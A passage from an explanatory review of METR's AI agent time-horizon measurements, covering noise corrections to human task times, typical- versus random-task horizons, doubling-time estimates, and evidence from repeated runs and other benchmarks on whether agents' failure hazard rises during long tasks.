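Barry first tried a crude remedy, reducing every human time above eight hours to eight. This lowered recent agents' 50% horizons by 10% to 15% and had less effect on older agents and on 80% horizons. Some 50% horizons stayed above eight hours, which Barry took as a sign that wild overestimates of long tasks had not caused them. This fits Cotra's report that Opus 4.6 succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, but reliably on only four. After the cap, however, any horizon above eight hours lies beyond all the data, so its exact value depends on the slope of the fitted curve.

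The second remedy was SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation. One can't remove unknown errors from the human times, but one can add more and see what happens. Barry created 200 noisier copies of the data at each of several noise levels and refitted the curve to each copy. If $\lambda$ is the added noise variance as a multiple of what the data already contain, Barry assumed that the horizon changes by a factor of $e^{\gamma\lambda}$ and estimated $\gamma$ from the simulations. Setting $\lambda = -1$ then gives the horizon with no noise at all:

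$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h\,e^{-\gamma}.$$

For the logistic fit to Opus 4.6, $e^{-\gamma}$ is about 0.64, which reduces 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes. Here are the corrected horizons for the same four curves, on all tasks and on the private ones only:

| Curve | 50%, all tasks | 80%, all tasks | 50%, private tasks | 80%, private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 7 h 38 min | 76 min | 5 h 20 min | 61 min |
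| Logistic, own slope, ceiling 0.995 | 7 h 4 min | 85 min | 5 h 9 min | 71 min |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | 74 min | 5 h 13 min | 67 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | 7 h 51 min | 90 min | 5 h 36 min | 63 min |

The correction reduced the ratio of the longest to the shortest 50% horizon on the full suite from 1.44 to 1.15. The horizons from the three curves with their own slopes fell by 36% to 39%, but the horizon from the shared-slope curve fell by only 6%, probably because data from 19 other agents had kept its slope from flattening as much. This suggests that much of the disagreement between curves came from noise in the human times. After the correction, the choice between private and public tasks matters more than the choice among these four curves.

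The size of the correction is much less certain than the agreement between the four curves suggests, because they all rely on the same noise estimates and the same extrapolation. When Barry added as much noise as the data already contained, the 50% horizon rose by anywhere from zero to 150%. Reversing that effect would lower the horizon by anywhere from zero to 60%. The method also failed for LOESS at 50%.

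Whether to correct the curve depends on how someone will use it. A person who knows how long a task really takes should use the corrected curve. The uncorrected curve suits a manager who, like METR's experts, has only a rough guess, because it already allows for errors in such guesses.

ErnestScribbler's check of November 2026 covers errors that don't average out. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3, which is more than any change of curve moved them. Barry's analysis also left out failed human attempts. If the 28% to 47% increase from counting them and the SIMEX reduction both applied to Opus 4.6 and multiplied, they would largely cancel, leaving its 50% horizon 6% to 18% below the published figure. The evidence on human times therefore doesn't clearly show that the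 published horizons are too long.

### A typical task or a random one

Tasks with the same true human time can still differ in difficulty for AI agents. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss points out that "80% success" can therefore mean either an 80% chance on a task of typical difficulty for its length or an 80% chance on a task drawn at random from those of that length. Moss calls the horizon based on the second meaning the marginal horizon, and argues that it is the one that matters in practice because nobody knows beforehand whether a task is typical.

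As in Nguyen and Fithian's Model 2, averaging over a spread of difficulties shortens the 80% horizon but not the 50% horizon. Suppose the worked agent's curve, with a slope of 0.8, describes tasks of typical difficulty. At every length, a third of the tasks are typical, a third are as hard as typical tasks ten times as long, and a third are as easy as typical tasks a tenth as long. On 85-minute tasks, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on the typical third, 39% on the hard third and 96% on the easy third. The average is 72%, because success on the hard third is 41 points lower than on the typical third, while success on the easy third is only 16 points higher. Averaging therefore shortens the 80% horizon from 85 minutes to 39.

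Moss fitted a Bayesian item response model to the TH1.1 data, giving each task its own difficulty, and found a far wider spread of difficulty than in this example. A sizeable share of tasks were as difficult as typical tasks 22 times their length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 21 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen one, while METR had reported about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons apply to typical tasks and are about ten times too long for randomly chosen ones.

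Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task definition. When METR fits the logistic curve, the points near one hour include every attempt at every one-hour task, hard or easy. METR never calculates an average difficulty for each length, so it has no way to estimate success on a typical task. Barry agreed and added that in a model without separate task difficulties, the spread in difficulty affects the shape of the curve. In the example above, a logistic curve through the random-task horizons at 50% and 80% would have a slope of about 0.55 instead of 0.8.

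Moss accepted that it was wrong to call METR's horizons typical-task horizons, but maintained that they were not marginal ones either, because METR never averages over a distribution of difficulties. Kwa and Barry have the stronger argument, because the share of passes among all one-hour tasks is already an average over those tasks' difficulties, whether or not the model includes a term for difficulty. However, the averaged curve may not be logistic, in which case the fitted 80% point will be somewhat off.

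That does not explain the numbers. For an agent that Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's model gave a horizon of about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one, compared with METR's 42 minutes. Barry had separately built a Bayesian model that also used the random-task definition, but its results differed from METR's in the opposite direction, with 80% horizons for recent agents about twice as long.

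Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human times are only estimates. Moss's model has a single measure of how far difficulty departs from human time, so errors in those estimates look like real differences in difficulty. Barry modelled tasks with estimated times separately from tasks with measured times, and defined the horizon for the measured ones alone. This would explain at least part of the gap, and Moss found the explanation plausible. Moss also thought that because the public data give only one human time per task, the results of modelling those times properly would depend heavily on prior assumptions.

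The exchange gives little support to the claim that METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long. Kwa expects that removing the noise in human times would raise the horizons, and Barry's SIMEX results for own-slope curves also show increases of about 10% to 20%. An 80% horizon could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but it is more likely to be too short than too long.

### What happens to the doubling time

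The doubling time changes much less than the horizons do. It moved by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. Moss's model, which estimates task difficulties and the trend together, gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's estimate for TH1.1. *How to game the METR plot* recovered the exponential trend from each agent's overall score and the distribution of task lengths, using a fixed slope of 0.7 and no information about which tasks the agent had passed.

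Gulyas compared trends under logistic and isotonic curves in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*. With logistic curves, the 50% and 80% horizons both doubled every 121 days, or grew about eightfold a year. With isotonic curves, the 50% horizon doubled every 130 days (sevenfold a year) and the 80% horizon every 111 days (almost tenfold a year). Gulyas also calculated a summary that uses the whole curve instead of the single point where it crosses 50% or 80%. This summary doubled every 128 days with logistic curves and every 130 days with isotonic curves.

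The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon does not fall steadily from agent to agent, although the isotonic figures might suggest that reliability is improving faster than the 50% horizon. The ratio was 3.8 for GPT-4, rose to 19 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell below 2 for GPT-5 and was back at 3.6 for GPT-5.2. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could explain the peak, because that version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 2.4 minutes, near the start of the stretch, and a 50% horizon of 45 minutes, past its end. A logistic curve smooths over flat stretches, so its trends for the 50% and 80% horizons may look more alike than they are.

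Comparisons between kinds of work are less reliable, because the slope varies much more from one kind to another. If agents' log odds of success rise by $a$ per month and fall by $b$ with each doubling of task length, the horizon doubles every $b/a$ months. When $a$ is 0.14, the doubling time is about four months if $b$ is 0.55, but less than one month if $b$ is 0.1. This is why Mertens and colleagues found fast-growing horizons with their nearly flat curve.

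Within METR's suite, the choice of curve can still change the apparent pace of the latest progress, because the alternatives that Barry tried mostly shorten the 50% horizons of the strongest agents. The SIMEX correction likewise had no substantial effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra gives horizons of about five hours for Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Taken literally, those figures imply a doubling time of two months. The shared slope gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 8.4 hours, and if the Opus 4.5 figure stayed the same, the doubling time would be 3.4 months. Two agents are too few to establish a trend, but a claim that progress has recently sped up should hold under both fits.

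For longer forecasts, the choice of success curve matters less than the assumed growth trajectory. If horizons double every 4.3 months, changing a horizon by a factor of 1.5 moves the date at which agents reach any given length by two and a half months, and a factor of two moves it by 4.3 months. Changing the trajectory moves Moss's average forecast for a 50% horizon of 125 years by 31 months, from July 2032 with steady exponential growth to December 2029 with accelerating quadratic growth. Both trajectories fit the existing data about equally well.

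## Can the curve show how agents fail within a task?

Hamilton's Weibull fits gave a shape $k$ below 1 for every agent, from which Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, infers from this that splitting a long plan among several agents is strictly worse than letting one agent retry, because each new agent starts again at the high early failure rate.

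Zhao proved that a success curve cannot support Ord's conclusion, however precisely METR measures it. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, and they suggest that the hazard is more likely to rise than to fall.

### How constant hazards add up to a falling one

Suppose half the tasks of every length are risky for an agent, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are safe, with a half-life of 16 hours. The agent's average success rate is 73% at one hour, 45% at four hours and 25% at 16 hours. At four hours it passes only 6% of the risky tasks, so 93% of its successes are on safe ones. The hazard of the combined curve therefore drops from 0.37 per hour at the start to 0.09 per hour at four hours, even though the hazard within each task is constant. A Weibull curve through the one-hour and 16-hour points would have a $k$ of 0.53.

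METR's success curves are averages of this kind. For a log-logistic curve with a slope of exactly 1, the mixture is easy to write down. If the hazard $\lambda$ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean $1/h$, the average success rate at length $t$ is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,h e^{-h\lambda}\,d\lambda = \frac{h}{h+t}.$$

Hilton derived this curve from a contest between agent and task. Hilton and Ord disagreed about what happens during a task, but their accounts can produce exactly the same success curve when tasks differ in difficulty.

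More generally, every log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less is a mixture of constant hazards. Zhao also allows the hazard to change during a task. In this model, the chance of success on one task is

$$p = e^{-Z(t/s)^k},$$

where $Z$ is the difficulty of the task for its length and $k$ is the shape of the hazard within a task, the same for all tasks. The success curve is the average of $p$ over all values of $Z$. Zhao shows that a log-logistic curve with slope $\beta$ can come from any $k$ of at least $\beta$ and from no smaller one. Averaging over tasks of different difficulty makes the curve shallower than the curves for single tasks, never steeper. The slope therefore sets a minimum for $k$ but no maximum.

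A Weibull success curve gives the same kind of minimum, so Hamilton's values of $k$ for people and agents show only that the shape parameter within a task is at least that large.

An agent's published 50% and 80% horizons are enough to check whether its curve leaves open how the hazard changes within tasks. The 80% horizon is $4^{-1/\beta}$ times the 50% horizon, so the ratio is at most a quarter exactly when $\beta$ is at most 1. If the ratio is below a quarter, the hazard within tasks could be falling, constant or rising. The agent in the worked example has an 80% horizon of 85 minutes and a 50% horizon of eight hours, a ratio of 0.18. All the ratios in METR's original study were a quarter or less.

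If the ratio is above a quarter, as it was in the Project Euler examples, only a rising hazard fits the model. But those ratios depend on how one measures human time.

### What a second run adds

If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to pass the same task twice in two runs as to pass one task that is twice as long and equally risky per minute. The agent in the worked example passes 36% of 16-hour tasks, so with a constant hazard it should pass both of two runs at an eight-hour task 36% of the time.

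For other hazards, suppose that the runs are independent once we know how difficult the task is. The chance that both succeed is then $p^2$, and averaging over tasks gives

$$\mathbb{E}[p^2] = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-2Z(t/s)^k}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-Z(2^{1/k}t/s)^k}\big] = S(2^{1/k}t),$$

where $S$ is the ordinary success curve. The curve for two successes is the ordinary curve moved towards shorter tasks by $1/k$ doublings of human time. For the worked agent, with a slope of 0.8 and a 50% horizon of eight hours, the chance of two successes at eight hours is $1/(1+2^{0.8/k})$.

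| $k$ | Hazard within a task | Shift, in doublings | Two successes at 8 hours | Length at which both runs succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falling | 1.25 | 33% | 3.4 hours |
| 1 | Constant | 1 | 36% | 4 hours |
| 2 | Rising | 0.5 | 43% | 5.7 hours |

All three rows have the same ordinary success curve. A larger $k$ makes the curve for each task steeper, so the shallow overall curve has to come from bigger differences between tasks. When tasks differ more, two runs of the same task agree more often. In the extreme case, where the agent always passes or always fails each task, two runs would both succeed 50% of the time.

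Nguyen and Fithian's finding that repeated runs usually all pass or all fail therefore suggests a large $k$. Zhao draws a similar conclusion from work by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of passing four times out of four. On average, these horizons were 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary ones on TH1.0 and 2.39 times shorter on TH1.1. The model predicts a factor of $4^{1/k}$, so $k$ would be about 1.6.

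Inferring whether the hazard rises or falls doesn't require the Weibull form. If the average hazard from the start of a task never rises as the task goes on, doubling the task's length at most doubles the total hazard. The chance of succeeding on two runs at one length is then no higher than on a single run at twice the length, so the shift must be at least one doubling. A shift of less than one doubling is evidence against a constant or falling hazard.

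### METR's runs re-examined

Zhao applied this test to the individual runs that METR published with TH1.0 and TH1.1. The method fits a logistic curve to an agent's success rates, then keeps the slope fixed and slides the curve towards shorter tasks until it matches how often both runs in a pair succeed. The distance it slides is the estimate of $1/k$. The confidence intervals come from resampling whole task families.

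A 95% interval for $1/k$ wholly above one would be evidence of a falling hazard. No agent had such an interval in any version of the analysis that Zhao counts as evidence, though these versions reuse the same runs and so aren't independent tests. This doesn't rule out a falling hazard, particularly for agents with wide intervals.

Most leading agents, defined as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, had intervals wholly below one. One possible reason is that METR launches runs in batches, and runs in the same batch may share a technical fault. Such a fault would make the runs agree for reasons unrelated to the task, and $k$ would look too large. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches, grouping runs by start time. This was possible for all five leading agents in TH1.0 and five of the ten in TH1.1.

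| Suite | Agent | Estimate of $1/k$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1.0 | o4-mini | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.76 |
| TH1.0 | o3 | 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.76 |
| TH1.0 | GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.54 |
| TH1.0 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.79 |
| TH1.0 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.61 |
| TH1.1 | Claude 4 Opus | 0.67 | 0.37 to 1.19 |
| TH1.1 | o3 | 0.46 | 0.21 to 0.88 |
| TH1.1 | GPT-5 | 0.45 | 0.23 to 0.82 |
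| TH1.1 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.97 |
| TH1.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.05 |

All five intervals in TH1.0 are below 1, as are three of the five in TH1.1. The two suites share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so the TH1.1 results are not independent confirmation. In TH1.0, the fitted slopes for o3 and GPT-5 are 1.07 and 1.11. For these models, the ordinary success curve already implies a $k$ above 1, so the repeated runs add less.

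The TH1.1 result is fragile. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, and all pairs of runs, none of the ten leading agents had an interval for $1/k$ below one. The same was true of the six agents that could be analysed on tasks with estimated times alone. Using fewer tasks widens the intervals, but the estimates also changed. Across all agents, the median $1/k$ was 0.66 on the full suite, 0.78 on tasks with measured times and 0.98 on tasks with estimated times. Pooling the two kinds of task may therefore have produced part of the apparent rise in the hazard. In TH1.0, three of the five leading agents still had intervals below one on tasks with measured times alone.

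### What the estimate assumes

The test assumes that the ordinary success curve is log-logistic, so it depends on the choice of curve, which is in dispute. Zhao also tried assuming only that success falls with task length. Every interval then included 1, and the intervals were too wide to support a firm conclusion.

The model also assumes that difficulty varies as much among one-minute tasks as among eight-hour tasks. This is doubtful for METR's suite, where the mix of task types changes with length. In Zhao's numerical examples, a changing mix made a true $1/k$ of 0.5 appear to be 0.32 in one case and 0.70 in another.

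Using runs from different batches removes only the correlation within a batch. If something other than the task's difficulty made runs agree across batches, the estimate of $k$ would still be too large. In one example, a leftover correlation of just 0.1 lowered $1/k$ from 0.5 to 0.37. The correlation would have to be much larger to overturn the results for leading agents. Moving their estimates to one would require at least 0.57 in TH1.0 and 0.26 in TH1.1.

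METR's choice of which tasks to rerun could also bias the estimate. For example, if METR reran the harder long tasks more often, a constant hazard could look like a falling one, with $1/k$ at 1.14 instead of 1. The run results alone can't show whether this happened.

Random errors in human times probably make a rising hazard harder to detect, because they stretch the horizontal distance between the two curves, which raises $1/k$. When Zhao applied METR's SIMEX correction, the median for leading agents fell from 0.52 to 0.43 in TH1.1 and from 0.39 to 0.34 in TH1.0. If the true times instead scatter around the recorded ones, as they might when an expert guesses a round number, the errors cause no bias and SIMEX overcorrects.

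### Two readings of a rising hazard

Even a perfectly measured $k$ above 1 would have two possible explanations. Suppose an agent passes one-hour tasks of some kind 90% of the time. With $k = 2$, doubling the length quadruples the total risk, so the agent passes two-hour tasks of the same kind $0.9^4$, or 66%, of the time. The second hour might be three times as risky as the first, perhaps because early mistakes cause later ones. Or both hours might be twice as risky as the one-hour task, because longer tasks are harder throughout.

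Only the first explanation involves a hazard that rises during the task. To read $k$ that way, we have to assume that the first hour of a two-hour task is just like a one-hour task. We can't test this assumption with METR's data, because each task appears at only one length.

The number of steps an agent takes is not a good measure of the task's length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated failures can stretch a task that needs 20 operations to 80. Long runs are often long because something has gone wrong, so a high failure rate late in long runs might be weak evidence of how the hazard changes.

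Zhao proposes cutting the same task to several lengths, running each version repeatedly and planting errors in some runs. Researchers have already tried parts of this on simpler tasks.

### The same operation, repeated

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five AI systems on repeating one simple operation many times in a single answer, without tools. The systems had to shift every letter of a string one place along the alphabet, add long numbers, or multiply strings of Pauli matrices (two-by-two matrices from quantum mechanics). Each length usually had 100 problems.

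Success fell faster than exponentially in all 19 combinations of system and task. Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain this, because averaging over them would have made the decline slower than exponential. A Weibull curve fitted best in 14 of the 19 combinations, and its $k$ must be above 1 for the decline to be faster than exponential. With a 13-letter alphabet, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell to 50% at 21 letters and GPT-5's at 167.

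Hou and colleagues also split the matrix problems into parts, gave each part to the system separately and had it combine the answers. This raised the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded half the time from about 80 matrices to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. Splitting would make no difference if the hazard were constant and would do harm if it were falling, as the forum post on agent economics argued. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash often made mistakes when combining the parts, which cancelled much of the benefit under strict scoring.

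These results are strong evidence that doubling the length of such a task more than doubles the risk. They don't show that later steps are riskier, because Hou and colleagues scored whole answers. A system given 40 letters might be less accurate from the first letter than a system given 20.

### Scoring every step

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* avoids this problem by scoring each step. The AI system receives a list of words, each paired with a number. On each turn it is given one word and has to look up the number and add it to a running total. Almost all the systems got the first step right, but even the best of those tested this way, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on single turns declined as the task went on, so the hazard rose.

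To find out why, the researchers rewrote the system's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors. Because the researchers chose the errors, harder tasks can't have caused both the early mistakes and the later ones. Very large systems performed almost perfectly with a long, correct history but still did worse after planted errors.

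Qwen3 systems that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Since o3 and GPT-5 also reason before answering, this mechanism may not explain the large $k$ that Zhao estimates for them.

A hazard can also rise for one part of a task but not another. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time. For each record, the model had to update a counter, do a small sum and say whether the record's code had appeared before. In 20 runs, the counter was never wrong and errors in the sums stayed roughly steady, but the hazard of misjudging whether a code was a repeat rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half to 0.011 in the second.

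But the later steps were also harder. A code that repeats after 150 or 300 steps can do so only late in the ledger, and later new codes have more old ones to be confused with. For codes that repeated after five or 40 steps, Qwen3-8B missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so its miss rate showed no sign of rising. Even when one task is scored step by step, then, a rising hazard may reflect harder steps rather than a less reliable system.

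### Chains that do better than expected

The evidence from chains of different jobs is less clear. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 AI systems on chains of up to 20 linked jobs on simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a record. The researchers cut each chain at every length, and each system attempted each version five times. The systems passed 93% of the single jobs. If jobs in a chain failed independently at the same rates, the systems would have passed 41% of the 20-job chains. In fact they passed 74%, excluding two groups of chains that no system could complete at that length.

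Much of this gap may come from the scoring, though it looks like a hazard that falls as the chain goes on. The grader checks only the last job and the earlier results it depends on, so a run can pass without doing every job properly. Wan and colleagues also found that a system that handles the early jobs in a chain tends to handle the later ones. If some runs are better than others, the average hazard will fall even when each run's hazard is constant, as it does with a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

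In 169 of the 219 failed runs on 20-job chains, the system brought the web service to the correct final state but then reported the wrong answer, so the failures were not concentrated early in the runs. Nearly all of these 169 runs came from two of the simulated services, so they are better evidence about those chains than about long tasks in general.

Results from real scientific work are harder still to interpret. *OmicsBench* (2026) tests agents on bioinformatics analyses carried out over several turns. Every agent scored lower on the second part of a session than on the first, and scores on later parts were also below the first in all but one case. But each part is a different piece of work, so the parts after the first may just be harder.

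An experiment on METR-style tasks could separate these explanations by starting some runs halfway through. On an eight-hour task with a clear midpoint, some runs would continue from the agent's own work and others would start from a correct half-finished version. If the agent does much better from the correct version, its own earlier mistakes are causing the later failures. If it does equally badly from both, the second half is probably harder. Repeating this on many tasks, with people timed separately on each half, would show whether the hazard changes within a task.
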